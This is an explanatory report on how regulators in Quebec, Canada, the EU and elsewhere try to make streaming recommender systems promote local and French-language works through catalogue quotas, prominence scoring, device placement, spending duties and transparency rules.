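# Making recommender systems serve public objectives set by regulators, such as the discoverability of local culture

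## What a recommender system does and what regulators ask of it

Streaming and video services use software called recommender systems to select and order items for each user, usually by predicting what that user will play. A growing number of governments want these systems to serve a public aim too, most often helping people discover songs, films and programmes from their own country or in their own language.

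When a listener in Montreal opens a music app, the app fills the screen with songs and playlists picked for that person. In December 2025, Quebec's legislature passed *An Act to affirm the cultural sovereignty of Québec* (Québec Official Publisher, 2025). The Act gives every person a right, within limits set by law, to the "discoverability" of original French-language cultural content. This means French songs should be easy for the Montreal listener to find, even when the listener isn't looking for them.

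The Act leaves the number of songs, the choice of songs and their position on the screen to later government regulations. The vote was unanimous (BNN Bloomberg, *Quebec targets streaming giants with new bill on French-language content*, 2025), but the Act takes effect only by decree (National Assembly of Québec, record of the Act, 2025). Plante (2026) reported in *Le PQ viserait à imposer 30 % de contenu francophone aux grandes plateformes* that the Parti Québécois wanted to impose 30% French-language content on the large platforms. Thirty percent of the catalogue, of the songs displayed and of the songs played would be three very different demands, and much of the difficulty of the subject comes from these differences.

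Quebec is one of several jurisdictions with such rules. *Audience at the centre* (2026), a study by the consultancy Nordicity for the Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission (CRTC), Canada's broadcasting regulator, compares national approaches. The European Union requires a minimum share of European works in each catalogue, and Australia is introducing rules on which apps a television must carry and show. South Korea imposes few such duties and instead spends on promotion, export, training and financing.

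### From catalogue to screen

*Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) describes the usual stages of a recommender system, drawing on a description by Thorburn, Bengani and Stray. Moderation first removes or flags items that break the platform's policies. Candidate generation then narrows the remaining items, potentially millions, to 500 or so that might plausibly interest the user. Next, the system scores each candidate by predicting how engaging the user will find it. Finally, re-ranking considers the items together and may, for example, spread out the top ten if they all come from one creator.

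The scoring stage is where the platform's aims turn into arithmetic. Brown reproduces a simplified formula for a social media feed, in which P stands for an estimated probability:

Value = 1 × P(like) + 3 × P(comment) + 10 × P(share) + 4 × (expected dwell time) − 6 × P(fake account) − 7 × P(low-quality news) − 10 × P(clickbait)

A likely share counts ten times as much as a likely "like", and probable clickbait lowers an item's score. A music service uses other signals, such as skips, likes, clicks and the playlists people build, but the principle is the same. Platforms already include aims other than engagement in the score, so adding another would not be unusual. This formula has no term for language or country, so under a formula like it, a French song rises only if the system predicts that this particular listener will engage with it.

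That prediction rests mostly on what the user did before and what similar users did with similar items. The system's recommendations therefore affect the data it later learns from. *Navigating Discoverability in the Digital Era* (Salganik, Wiratama and colleagues, 2024) describes this loop for music: the service presents some songs, and people's responses to them shape what it presents next. A song that nobody saw yields no responses. The paper also notes that a skip is weak evidence of dislike, since people skip songs they like.

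Brown goes further and argues that behavioural signals often miss what people would, on reflection, want to want. For example, a Montrealer might like to hear more French music but play the same American hits out of habit, and the system would learn that habit.

After re-ranking, someone still has to lay out the page: which row goes on top, how large the tiles are, what starts playing by itself. Salganik and colleagues cite research showing that a song's place within a playlist affects how many people play it. People work at this stage too. Local programming teams, Nordicity found, build shelves, collections and launch spotlights alongside the automated recommendations, and human curators also steer what the algorithms produce. A rule aimed only at "the algorithm" would therefore miss part of what fills the screen. (On a television there is a further layer, because the home screen and the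 buttons on the remote control decide which service a viewer meets first.)

The order of the stages also limits re-ranking, which can only use songs already selected as candidates. If 10 of the 500 candidates are in French, re-ranking can promote at most those 10 French songs, however strongly engineers weight it towards French.

### Why a radio quota does not carry over

A regulator can roughly control what radio listeners hear by setting shares of airtime, because everyone who tunes in gets the same schedule. If a station plays 100 songs a day and 40 of them are in French, a listener who tunes in at random hears French about 40% of the time.

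It was only ever approximate. Geist notes in *The Broadcast Panel Report and Discoverability of Canadian Content* that Canadian television broadcasters, who had to air a set percentage of Canadian programmes, were more likely to air them at less popular times. However, anyone could see this by looking at the schedule.

A streaming service has no common schedule. It shows each user a different page, which leaves out almost everything in the catalogue. Nordicity estimates that about 120,000 new tracks are uploaded to Spotify each day. Someone who listened to three-minute songs around the clock would hear 480 a day, or 0.4% of that number. A quota on the catalogue therefore guarantees very little about what anyone hears. A service could license enough old recordings to raise its share of French-language songs from 5% to 40% without changing any of the songs it shows a listener in Montreal.

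Counting what appears on screens comes closer to measuring discoverability, but averages can hide large differences between listeners. If 40% of all the songs displayed in Quebec were in French, the share could be 40% for every listener, or two listeners in five could have seen only French songs while the rest saw none.

Audiences have meanwhile moved online. Lacombe (2025), in *Loi affirmant la souveraineté culturelle du Québec*, the memo in which Quebec's culture minister presented the bill to cabinet, cites a survey in which 76% of people aged 18 to 34 subscribed to at least one online music service, compared with 40% of the whole population. Nordicity concludes that radio quotas and the other older policy tools have become much less effective, and that domestic content makes up a smaller share of listening on streaming services than on regulated radio.

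### Being findable and being shown

Quebec's legislators defined discoverability as the online availability of content and its ability to be found easily among other content, "in particular by a person not searching for it". The wording closely follows an earlier definition by the Mission franco-québécoise, a joint French and Quebec study, and the CRTC has adopted a similar one. Prominence is a narrower term for placing a work, a service or an app where users readily see it.

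Nordicity interviewed people across the industry and found no single definition of discoverability. Salganik and colleagues define it as the likelihood that someone will interact with an item. A French song that appeared at the top of every screen in Montreal but that nobody played would be about as discoverable as a song can be under the legal definition, and hardly discoverable under theirs. The legal definition concerns opportunity, while the researchers' definition also depends on the audience's taste. A regulator who switches from one definition to the other therefore changes what the platform must achieve.

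The phrase about people who aren't searching matters because discovery can be active or passive. In active discovery, which the industry calls "lean-forward", someone types a title or follows an artist, and finding the work depends mostly on accurate metadata (structured data about a work, such as its creators and language). In passive or "lean-back" discovery, someone opens the app and accepts what it offers, so what they find depends on the rows on the home page, the playlists and the quality of the recommendations. The two blend within a single session. Streaming services told Nordicity that all use is ultimately interactive, because users start every session and keep shaping it with their signals.

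According to survey figures in Lacombe's memo, 92% of Quebecers who use the internet to discover films and series use streaming platforms to do so, 77% ask people they know and 60% type keywords into a search engine. Of those who discover things on the platforms, 97% have used personalised recommendations at least sometimes. That 97% includes occasional users, and the figures don't measure how many discoveries each route produced, but they suggest that search accounts for only part of discovery.

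### From a purpose to a change in what people hear

Between the reason for a rule and its result lie several translations, and each can lose part of the purpose. In the Montreal case they run like this:

1. Legislators have a public purpose. In the Act's preamble they want to preserve French and Quebec culture, and they mention young people's attachment to the Quebec nation.
2. They write a legal text. It covers original French-language content "from Québec or elsewhere in the world", so a pop song from Paris serves the rule as well as one from Saguenay, and an English-language song by a Montreal band doesn't serve it. This was deliberate. Lacombe reports the advisory committee's reasoning that a language test would complement federal support for Canadian works and attract allies abroad.
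3. Officials define the eligible works, meaning the ones that count. Someone has to decide about the song with French verses and an English chorus.
4. Someone picks a measure. In *The Path Forward* (2026), the CRTC found no widely accepted method for measuring how available and visible content is on the various platforms.
5. Engineers alter the ranking to move that measure. A row of French songs at the bottom of the page might count as display even if few people scroll that far.
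6. Listeners respond, or don't. They may skip every French song, or find a band they go on to follow for years.

Making a recommender serve a public objective means specifying a value to an optimizer. The recommender searches for the page with the highest score, and the vitality of a language affects the outcome only to the extent that someone has turned it into a quantity in that score or a constraint on it. That quantity is a measurable proxy for the goal, and it can stop tracking the goal once people optimize for it. The company is also an optimizer, and it has a strong incentive to look for the cheapest way to comply.

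Lacombe's memo describes platforms as organising access to culture according to objectives, such as purely economic ones, that are not necessarily aligned with cultural diversity. The platforms' own target relies on plays and skips, which are poor proxies for what listeners value. Regulators are therefore intervening in a system that already fails to give people exactly what they want, but adding a second imperfect measure does not automatically correct the first.

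### The reasons for intervening, and the doubt

Lacombe presents Quebec's law as necessary for the long-term survival of the province's language and culture, and cites a finding that only 17% of people listen most often to songs in French. Among the 10,000 most-played tracks on streaming services in Quebec in 2023, 8.5% were in French and 85.7% in English.

Another reason is cultural citizenship, the idea that access to one's own culture is part of belonging to a society and shouldn't depend on what sells. For this reason, Quebec's Charter of human rights and freedoms now includes the right to discoverability among its social and economic rights.

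Another argument for regulation is market failure. If listeners never come across the local songs they would have enjoyed, that demand won't show up in their plays, and the feedback loop keeps the songs obscure. A study for the ministry lends this some support, finding that 91.8% of the 15-to-20-year-olds surveyed had trouble spotting French-language Quebec culture on online platforms, including social media.

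Geist questioned in 2020 whether Canadians struggle to find Canadian content, as a federal review panel had claimed when it called for discoverability rules. The panel's footnotes cited two reports for the claim. One surveyed 1,000 people in the United States and had nothing to do with Canada. The other found that Canadians' experiences varied and that they discovered content mainly by word of mouth. Geist also searched for "Canada" on a new Netflix account and got a section of Canadian titles. On this view, a service that can lose subscribers at any time has no motive to hide what they want to watch.

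The criticism about the footnotes is fair. The search test is weaker. A reader replied under the post that the problem is the publicity behind American titles and the lack of prominence for Canadian ones, not whether a search engine can find the word "Canada". The point about incentives has a similar limit, because people won't cancel over the absence of a show they have never heard of.

The platforms also dispute the diagnosis. The Digital Media Association (DIMA, 2025) told Quebec's legislators that its members already promote French-language music and that listening to it is growing strongly each year. Such listening can grow while its share of the total stays flat, because all streaming is growing. Total plays in Quebec rose 16% in 2023, according to the figures in Lacombe's memo.

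Benoît Dubreuil, Quebec's French Language Commissioner and a supporter of the law, concludes that algorithms do not seem to be the origin of the province's weak listening in French. His study, *Écoute musicale en ligne* (Commissaire à la langue française, 2026), compares Quebec with the rest of Canada and 24 European countries. Artists singing in the national language get 12% of plays in Quebec, against 45% in France, 34% in Finland and 25% in Denmark. People in Finland and Denmark use recommenders too, so the software alone can't easily explain the gap. Dubreuil adds that algorithms may help keep music in French a niche, because they favour music that is already popular and closely linked to other popular music. The study suggests other causes, including widespread knowledge of English, listening habits handed down from earlier generations, and a market poorly connected to the rest of the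 French-speaking world. Gaps in what Quebec artists produce may matter too. Only 22% of rap plays in Quebec are in French, while in most of the countries compared, 40% to 60% of rap plays are in the country's own language.

This doesn't defeat the case for regulation, because changing the ranking can be worthwhile even if the ranking didn't cause the problem. It does lower what anyone should expect from changing the ranking alone, and Dubreuil's proposals also cover schools, public spaces and support for new music. The request concerning algorithms is modest. Noovo Info, in *Les Québécois se distinguent par leur manque d'intérêt envers les artistes nationaux* (2026), reported that Dubreuil wants the government to implement the discoverability law so that, at a minimum, algorithms do no harm to French-language content. Even that standard needs a baseline for measuring harm, which could be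 a ranking by popularity, a random draw from the catalogue, or what the Montreal listener would have picked from a fuller choice.

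## Choosing the kind of rule: catalogue shares, placement duties and process duties

A government that wants people to come across local works can regulate which works a service stocks, which apps appear when a television switches on, how much a company spends on local production, or how a company explains and examines its own ranking. The European Union and its member states regulate all four, through laws written at different times and for different reasons. The duties that are easiest to check tend to be those that deal least directly with the personalised recommendations each user sees.

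### A share of the catalogue

Europe's main rule on local works is in the Audiovisual Media Services Directive (AVMSD), which sets minimum standards that each member state writes into its own law. For television, the directive reserves most transmission time for European works. Video on demand has no transmission time, so it needed a different rule. Cole, Costa e Silva and colleagues (2022) trace how that rule developed in *Prominence of European works and of services of general interest*. At first, on-demand services only had to promote the production of European works and access to them, and the law mentioned a share of the catalogue, or prominence within it, as possible ways to do so. In 2018 lawmakers made both compulsory. Under Article 13, European works must now make up at least 30% of an on-demand catalogue, and the service must give them prominence.

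A rule on catalogue shares has to specify what to count. Under the European Commission's 2020 guidelines on Article 13, services count titles rather than hours or views, and one season of a series is one title. A ten-hour season of a Danish drama therefore counts the same as a 70-minute documentary. A service whose catalogue varies by country has to reach 30% in each national catalogue.

Suppose a service offers 1,000 titles in Austria, of which 250 are European. It can reach a 30% European share by adding 72 European titles or by deleting 167 non-European ones.

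Small services are exempt. Under the guidelines, these are usually services with annual turnover of no more than €2 million or an audience below 1% of the country's users of such services. A member state can also waive the rule where a service's theme makes it impracticable, as it might for a service devoted to Japanese animation.

An official can check a catalogue share from a spreadsheet of titles and countries of origin, without knowing how the recommender ranks them. The rule governs only the catalogue, so the company still decides how to select from it, including which European titles ever become candidates for a given viewer.

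France's 2021 decree on on-demand services requires catalogues to contain 60% European works, twice the EU minimum, and 40% works originally made in French. But Article 13 applies a state's catalogue share only to services under its jurisdiction, which usually means services based there. Netflix runs its European business from the Netherlands, so Dutch rules govern the share in the catalogue it offers French viewers. Article 13 does let a state demand financial contributions from services that are based elsewhere in the EU but target its audience.

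### Italy's points for prominence

The "prominence" requirement in Article 13 is much vaguer than the 30% share. The directive's introductory recitals refer to making European works easier to access, and suggest means such as a dedicated section or banners. The film news site Cineuropa lists techniques from various countries, including trailers, social media reviews and subscription campaigns, and reports that only Italy gives them scores.

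AGCOM, Italy's communications regulator, attached a table of points to a decision of April 2018. AGCOM's *Definizione dei criteri tecnici ed editoriali di messa in rilievo delle opere* (2018) sorts the accepted measures into two groups. Whatever algorithms it uses for personalisation, a service needs at least 10 points for measures in the catalogue and at least 15 for promotion. These are the catalogue measures:

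| Measure in the catalogue | Points |
|---|---|
| At least 30% of the works that the service makes visible are European | 7 |
| At least 20% of the works highlighted in the main sections are European | 7 |
| A permanent home-page section or banner leads to all the European works | 4 |
| European works stay in the catalogue for at least seven days, licences permitting | 3 |
| Users can search the whole catalogue by nationality | 3 |
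| Descriptions show that a work is European | 3 |

A service could pass with a 30% visible share and a country label (7 + 3 points). It could also pass with a banner, a nationality search and a country label (4 + 3 + 3), but then nothing in the catalogue group would set how many European works users see. The three lowest-scoring measures total only 9 points, so every service must adopt at least one of the three highest-scoring measures.

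The visible share requirement is also weaker than it looks. A work counts as visible if the service presents it in the same ways as other works, for example with posters, titles or trailers. A service that uses several of these can choose which ones to use to reach the 30%, so it might meet the threshold with titles alone and show trailers only for Hollywood productions.

The only measure that applies to the recommender is in the promotion group. A service earns 5 points if at least 20% of the suggestions it bases on a user's past viewing are European works. The table doesn't specify whether this applies to each user or on average, or where in the row the works must appear, so the European titles could fill the last two places out of ten. The measure is also optional, because a service needs only 15 of the promotion group's 37 points. It can earn those with an annual month-long event (6),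 social media promotion (5) and emails in which 30% of the works are European (4).

The Italian table gives companies certainty and a choice of methods, and gives the regulator something definite to inspect. It does this by making very different measures interchangeable. Labelling a film as Italian earns 3 points, while changing a fifth of all personalised suggestions earns 5, and the table doesn't explain why the second is worth less than twice the first, so a company that wants to comply cheaply will start with the labels.

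In 2014, AGCOM proposed cutting the quota for either content or investment by 20% for services that adopted prominence measures, according to IRIS Merlin, a legal newsletter of the European Audiovisual Observatory. A 30% catalogue quota would have fallen to 24%. That would be a reasonable trade-off if the smaller stock of works got more views as a result, but nobody could know without measuring the views. D'Arma and Gangemi, in *(Un)welcome guests*, describe how Italian policy-makers then set out in 2017 to adopt a far more stringent system of quotas.

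### Which apps a television shows first

The AVMSD also uses the word "prominence" in Article 7a, but for something quite different. The article allows but does not oblige member states to ensure that audiovisual services "of general interest" are easy to find. The prominence goes to a broadcaster's channel or app rather than to a film, and the duty usually falls on whoever makes the television or its software.

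Germany's State Media Treaty, an agreement among its federal states, requires the main screens of televisions and similar devices to make public broadcasters easy to find, along with private ones that add particular "public value". Media regulators choose the private broadcasters for three years at a time, using criteria such as the amount of news, regional reporting and European production.

Under the UK's Media Act 2024, public service broadcasters must offer designated apps to the main television platforms, which must carry them and give them "appropriate" prominence (Ledger 2026, *Reform of AVMSD*). (Ledger wrote the paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, with support from AGCOM, TikTok, the broadcasting group MediaForEurope and Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator.) The rules cover platforms with at least 700,000 active users, and Ofcom has proposed designating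 15 platforms. The duties were not yet in force when Ledger wrote in June 2026. Under another part of the Act, voice assistants in smart speakers and car systems will have to provide UK radio stations without charging the stations, and won't be allowed to put their own advertising before a station's stream.

France's rules cover interfaces on devices that a company sells or leases to more than 150,000 users a year, or that more than 3 million people use each month. In Australia, televisions and streaming devices made on or after 10 January 2026 must come with free-to-air broadcasters' apps installed and visible on the main screen.

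Placement is easy to check, because an inspector can buy a television and look at its home screen. Much of that screen is the same for everyone who owns the model, which makes it the closest remaining equivalent to the old broadcast schedule.

It is difficult to decide which services should be given prominence. Under Italy's 2024 guidelines, which covered smartphones and games consoles as well as televisions, AGCOM found that more than 700 commercial services could qualify, IRIS Merlin reported. That is too many for a screen to make any of them prominent. AGCOM proposed to change which services qualify and to give them a smaller part of the home page. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, the revised guidelines of October 2025 favour the public broadcaster and several kinds of commercial service, including registered news channels and children's and local services.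 AGCOM will publish the list and update it every year. Viewers may still rearrange their own screens, but the guidelines treat rearrangement by an algorithm differently.

### Promoting an app is not promoting a work

Cole and colleagues point out that Article 7a of the directive refers to services of general interest, while the recital that explains it refers to content. A rule can easily make a service prominent without doing the same for particular content. Suppose a British viewer's television opens with a large BBC iPlayer tile. The tile may bring the viewer into iPlayer, where the BBC's editors and recommender determine what appears. It does nothing for a Welsh drama on Netflix, and it promotes an American film on iPlayer as much as a British one.

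This may not matter much for news, since the case for favouring a broadcaster rests on how it works as an institution. It matters a great deal for films and songs, because a rule on apps helps local works only to the extent that the favoured apps carry more of them and show them prominently. A public broadcaster's app will probably do both, but that isn't certain.

App placement has also become less effective as viewing has moved into other apps. YouTube accounted for 22% of all video viewing among British 16-to-34-year-olds in 2024, and 28% among children aged 4 to 15, according to Ofcom figures that Ledger cites. Across the EU, it now accounts for almost as much viewing time as all subscription video services combined. A viewer who goes straight to YouTube passes the broadcasters' tiles once and then watches from YouTube's own feed. Ledger found in June 2026 that no prominence rule had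 yet applied to video-sharing platforms or other large online platforms.

In July 2025 Ofcom recommended that the UK government consider legislating for the prominence of public service content on YouTube. It also urged YouTube and the broadcasters to agree on prominence themselves, on fair commercial terms. Ofcom warned that extending the idea to social media would be complex to implement. On a television, "appropriate prominence" might mean a tile in the first row. A social media feed never ends and differs for every user, so a regulator would have to specify how often a work should appear, to whom, how high up, and in place of what.

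Placement duties also raise a legal problem. EU law shields platforms from liability for much of what users upload, and the AVMSD treats video-sharing platforms as having no editorial responsibility for those uploads. Ledger asks how this would fit with a duty to promote certain content, since a platform that selects programmes on the state's orders looks somewhat more like an editor. Ledger nonetheless sees limited value in discussing prominence rules that could never apply to a broad range of platforms, and for now favours Ofcom's suggestion of voluntary deals.

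### Paying for supply

A state can require companies to fund local works instead of regulating what people see. Under a law Australia's parliament passed in November 2025, a streaming service with more than a million Australian subscribers must spend at least 10% of its total Australian expenditure, or 7.5% of its Australian revenue, on new local drama, children's programmes, documentaries, and arts and educational programmes. The expenditure formula is cheaper for any company whose Australian expenditure is less than three quarters of its Australian revenue. Italy also has a spending duty, and its level is negotiable. After the European Commission objected to a draft, Italy cut the share of net turnover that on-demand services must invest in European works from 20% to 16%.

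Auditors can check a spending duty from a company's accounts, although they have to agree on which costs count. The duty does not regulate how titles are ranked, so a company could finance a dozen Australian dramas and show them to hardly anyone in Australia. But it has some reason to find an audience for dramas it paid to make, which it may not have for old titles licensed to fill a quota.

Spending duties make sense when there are too few good local works, because placing the existing ones more prominently will mostly irritate people. If the works exist but nobody sees them, funding more production just adds to the number that go unseen. The gap in rap listening that Quebec's French Language Commissioner found could have either cause.

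### Duties about the process

The EU's Digital Services Act regulates how platforms run their recommenders without prescribing a result. Article 27 requires online platforms to state in their terms and conditions the main parameters of their recommender systems, why some matter more than others, and any options users have to change those parameters. Article 38 also requires very large platforms, those with 45 million or more monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling.

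Under Article 27, a platform with a scoring formula like the one in the previous section would have to explain that likes, comments and shares raise an item's ranking, and roughly how much each matters. It wouldn't have to add a term for language to the formula. Switching off profiling could help or hurt local works. A listener in Tallinn who likes Estonian music would probably see less of it in a feed ranked by worldwide popularity than in a personalised one.

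Articles 34 and 35 go further by requiring very large platforms and search engines to assess the risks their services create, including to media freedom and pluralism, and to take measures to reduce them, which may include changing the recommender. Ledger calls the provision powerful but notes that the Commission had not yet investigated any company over media pluralism. Each company first assesses its own risks, and Article 34 does not name risks to local culture, so a regulator would have to argue that pluralism covers it. The Act also defines an online platform as a service that hosts what others supply, which includes YouTube and TikTok but generally excludes services like Netflix that choose their own catalogue.

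German law reaches further in one respect. The State Media Treaty applies to "media intermediaries", which Ledger takes to include Spotify as well as YouTube. They must disclose the main criteria they use to select, present and weight content, and must not discriminate between journalistic offerings. A duty not to discriminate can conflict with a duty to favour certain content, so a country that has both needs to be clear about which content each one covers.

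The European Media Freedom Act gives users some control. From 2027, Article 20 will entitle people to change the settings, including the defaults, of any device or interface that manages access to media services, so that the offer fits their interests. National prominence rules under Article 7a of the Audiovisual Media Services Directive stay in place, so a regulator can decide what appears first on a new television, and the owner can then move it. Someone who wants more Slovenian films could use this right to get them, where the interface offers such a setting, but the right does little for people who aren't looking for anything in particular.

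### Europe's pending revision

The Commission must evaluate the AVMSD by 19 December 2026 and propose changes where appropriate, according to the law blog Inside Global Tech. It began in November 2025 with *Commission seeks views and information* (2025), which included questions about the visibility of European media. A later consultation included a direct question on whether prominence should extend to recommender systems and news feeds. Ledger expected a proposal in the third quarter of 2026, but on 23 November a Commission vice-president announced that the revision would not come until the first quarter of 2027, according to Satellifacts' *Directive SMA* (2026). Any proposals will therefore miss the December deadline, and the 2018 rules remain in force.

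Governments had already complained about those rules. In the Council of the European Union's *Council conclusions on the assessment of the legal framework* (2025), ministers found it unclear how far a state can impose prominence rules on companies established in another member state. The gap is serious because most large platforms and device makers are established elsewhere.

In May 2026, eleven countries, including France, Germany, Italy, Poland and Spain, called for binding rules on the discoverability and prominence of media services and content. The rules proposed in their joint note, the Council of the European Union's *Strenghtening of independent and pluralistic European media landscape* (2026), would cover very large platforms, search engines and "possibly also AI services". The countries want a common technical framework, with each country still deciding which services and content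 are of general interest. Their argument is mainly about reliable information and fair competition for advertising. Local drama and music would benefit only if a country decided they were of general interest.

In July the Media Board (2026), which brings together the EU's national media regulators, also proposed making general-interest services easier to find in recommender systems and "emerging AI-driven interfaces", with more harmonised requirements across the EU. But it would let each member state choose to have no such scheme, so it is asking for less than the eleven governments. The Board considers the quotas for European works effective and calls prominence duties essential as catalogues fragment. Its members enforce these quotas, and it doesn't say whether "effective" means that European works fill 30% of catalogues or that Europeans watch one another's films.

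It is unclear how prominence would work in a chatbot. Someone who asks for a film to watch tonight may get three titles and no home page, so a single favoured title would take up a third of the display. Ledger observed in June that chatbots fit poorly into the Digital Services Act, because the definition of an online platform depends on hosting. In August the Commission avoided this problem for ChatGPT by designating it a very large online search engine (European Commission, *Gesetz über digitale Dienste*, 2026). The designation makes ChatGPT subject to the risk-assessment duties but does not require it to recommend European films.

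The industry's public response has been mild. Netflix, Amazon Prime Video, YouTube and Samsung joined broadcasters, producers and consumer groups at a meeting with the European Commission in May. According to the Commission's summary (European Commission, 2026), participants broadly agreed that supporting European production and keeping European content visible remain valid aims, but had "nuanced perspectives" on how to do it, and some asked for simpler reporting. Agreeing on aims commits a company to very little, since the choice of rule determines whether it has to license more titles, redesign a home screen, pay producers or alter its ranking. Burnod (2026) reports in *Directive SMA* that Catherine Pégard, at the French National Assembly in November, defended keeping and consolidating the existing combination of quotas, prominence and financing.

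The rules compare as follows:

| Kind of rule | What it fixes | What the company still decides | How an outsider can check it | Distance from what people see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogue share (AVMSD Article 13; France) | The proportion of eligible titles on offer | Which titles to stock and whether to show them | Count a list of titles | Far, since most titles never reach a given user's screen |
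| Scored prominence measures (Italy) | A minimum number of points | Which measures to take | Inspect pages and campaigns; personal suggestions require the service's data | Anything from a country label to a share of personal suggestions |
| Placement on devices (Germany, UK, Italy, France, Australia) | Which services are easy to find on the main screen | The design of the rest of the screen; each app's owner decides what it shows inside | Switch on the device | Very close for apps, far for individual works |
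| Spending duty (Australia, Italy) | Money for local production | Which works to fund and how to promote them | Audit the accounts | Far, since it adds works without placing them |
| Transparency and risk assessment (Digital Services Act) | What the company must disclose and examine | The ranking, unless a risk requires a change | Read the disclosures; testing them requires data | Close to the ranking, but may leave it unchanged |
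| Right to customise (Media Freedom Act, from 2027) | The user's power to change settings | The defaults, within national prominence rules | Try the settings | Close for people who use the right, far for everyone else |

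## Setting outcomes and leaving the method to the platform: Canada and Quebec

Most of Europe's rules specify what a company must stock, where a television must place an app or what a platform must disclose. Canada's federal Parliament instead described a result, that people should come across Canadian works, and let each company decide how its recommender would achieve it. More than three years later, the CRTC has a detailed framework, but no streaming service appears to have a binding discoverability target yet.

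### A duty to recommend, and a limit on the regulator

Canada's *Online Streaming Act* (2023) brought streaming companies under the Broadcasting Act, which already governed radio and television. This includes music services, because a "program" in Canadian broadcasting law can be a song as well as a film. The Broadcasting Act doesn't cover videos that people upload to social media unless regulations bring them in.

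*The CRTC will go ahead with Cancon rules the U.S. opposes* (Karadeglija, 2026) quotes the central passage on Canadian content, or "Cancon". Streaming services "shall clearly promote and recommend Canadian programming" in English, French and Indigenous languages. They must also ensure that "any means of control of the programming" produces results that let people discover this programming. That phrase seems broad enough to cover search boxes, filters and recommenders.

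Despite the word "shall", this passage is part of the Act's statement of broadcasting policy, which guides the CRTC. A company gets a specific duty only when the CRTC makes an order or regulation. The CRTC can set conditions on how a service presents programmes for people to choose from, including the discoverability of Canadian programmes and original French-language programmes. It can also demand audience data, as long as the data can't identify individuals.

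Parliament put a limit on the power over presentation. The CRTC may not use it to require a specific computer algorithm or source code.

The Act protects a company's choice of method, but the CRTC can still set a target that forces the ranking to change. Suppose 8 of every 100 songs that a music service displays in Canada are Canadian, and the CRTC sets a condition requiring 20. The company could add a bonus for Canadian songs to its scoring formula, reserve places for them at the re-ranking stage, pull more of them in as candidates, or pay editors to build playlists. The CRTC would have stayed within the Act's limit because it named none of these methods, but the company would still have to change what it shows people.

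Setting an outcome becomes harder to distinguish from prescribing an algorithm as the target gets more detailed. If the CRTC required at least three of the first ten songs on every user's home page to be Canadian, nearly every engineer would comply in the same way, by checking the top ten and moving up the best-scoring Canadian songs until there were three. The CRTC would have settled most of what the re-ranking step does without writing any code. But a looser target, such as an average of 20% Canadian songs, can still leave many listeners with hardly any. So the conditions that best protect listeners who don't look for Canadian music are also the closest to prescribing an algorithm, which Parliament ruled out.

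There is still a sensible case for barring the CRTC from prescribing algorithms. Companies rebuild their recommenders constantly, so a rule that named an algorithm would soon be obsolete. The CRTC also knows much less about each system than the people who run it. A rule that sets an outcome can still apply after the software changes, as long as someone can measure that outcome.

### What the CRTC expects

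The CRTC issued its discoverability policy, 2026-95, on 21 May 2026, after receiving 135 written submissions and hearing 66 parties over three weeks in June and July 2025. The policy defines content and services as discoverable if they are "available and visible to audiences", including people who are not actively seeking them. This definition covers both the app on a television and the drama inside the app, which Europe's rules often treat separately.

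The CRTC derives three outcomes from this definition and expects everyone in the broadcasting system to work towards them. It also lists examples of commitments a company might make, but companies can propose others.

| Expected outcome | Some of the CRTC's examples |
|---|---|
| **Access:** people can find and play Canadian and Indigenous works of every kind, and reach Canadian and Indigenous services, without difficulty | Filters for content available in French or originally made in French; equitable treatment in search results; easier installation of local streaming apps on smart televisions |
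| **Prominence:** companies present and promote this content and these services prominently | Canadian titles in general categories and playlists; equitable access to prominent impressions (an impression is one display of an item to one user); a percentage of prominent advertising space for Canadian services; joint marketing at music festivals |
| **Measurement:** companies transparently measure availability, prominence and consumption, and the effect of the steps they take | Records of the catalogue through the year; counts of impressions and of how often people click on them; viewing and listening figures, with targets for them; data that shows producers how audiences reached their works |

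These examples vary widely in how much a company would have to change. A French-language filter is inexpensive and useful, but it helps only people who are already looking for something in French, and it leaves the home page unchanged. Equitable access to prominent impressions could mean changing the ranking for millions of users. Italy's regulator assigned points to the items on its list and set a minimum total, but the CRTC has attached no weights, so much depends on what it will accept from each company.

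The examples also include targets for viewing and listening, although the CRTC's definition concerns only whether people can see the works. A company controls what it displays but has much less control over what people enjoy. A service that raised the Canadian share of its impressions from 5% to 10%, but the Canadian share of viewing only from 4% to 4.5%, would do very well on the first measure and poorly on the second. The CRTC wants companies to report both and hasn't decided which one the target should apply to.

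### Out of the Canadian row

The most demanding part of the policy concerns where Canadian works appear. The CRTC wants them to appear consistently across landing pages, recommendations, categories, carousels and playlists, rather than be confined to "Canada-specific silos". It also wants them presented on equitable terms with everything else, including the platform's own productions. For now this is guidance, and it will bind a company only if the CRTC writes it into that company's conditions.

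The CRTC allows platforms to put Canadian works in dedicated rows, but it wants them in the general rows as well. A row labelled "Canadian films" is the obvious way to comply with a discoverability rule, because it is easy to build and easy for an inspector to find. But it mostly serves people who already want to watch a Canadian film. Someone who wants a thriller looks in the thriller row, and is unlikely to see a Toronto thriller that appears only in the Canadian one.

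The recommender operates mostly in the general rows, so this expectation affects personalised ranking more than the others do. How much it requires depends on what "equitably" means, and the CRTC doesn't choose between the possible readings. Suppose a service has 1,000 thrillers, 60 of them Canadian, and a row that displays 50. If "equitably" means judging every title by how likely people are to play it, perhaps one Canadian thriller gets in, and the company can say that it already complies. If it means in proportion to the catalogue, three get in. The Act's language about promoting and recommending suggests more than three, since a title that gets only its proportional share is hardly being promoted.

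It is firmer about services, which should get visibility "no less favourable" than that of comparable foreign ones. That test works reasonably well for two news apps in an app store, but it would be much harder to apply to films, because people could easily disagree about which Hollywood thriller is comparable to one from Toronto.

### A cycle of commitments

The CRTC plans to refine this approach in four stages. The first was publishing the framework, and the next is a public consultation on "tailored conditions of service", which are requirements set individually for each company. Companies will have to offer concrete commitments. They are to start by measuring discoverability and consumption on their own platforms to establish a baseline, then work towards measurable targets based on outcomes.

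After that, companies report on what they did and whether it worked. If it didn't, the CRTC may change their conditions. The CRTC's first review of the whole sector comes after three years of measurement and reporting. It may then set more specific or industry-wide requirements, or add none where companies are fully meeting their targets.

Suppose a film service's baseline shows that Canadian films get 6% of impressions and 5% of viewing. The service commits to raising impressions to 9% by placing Canadian titles in its general rows. A year later it has reached 9%, but viewing has barely changed. Under a fixed quota, the service would have complied and would not have to do anything more. Under the CRTC's plan, it also has to report on whether its efforts had any effect, and the CRTC can ask for something different, such as better matching of titles to viewers. The best argument for the cycle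 is that it lets the service and the CRTC learn from a failed attempt.

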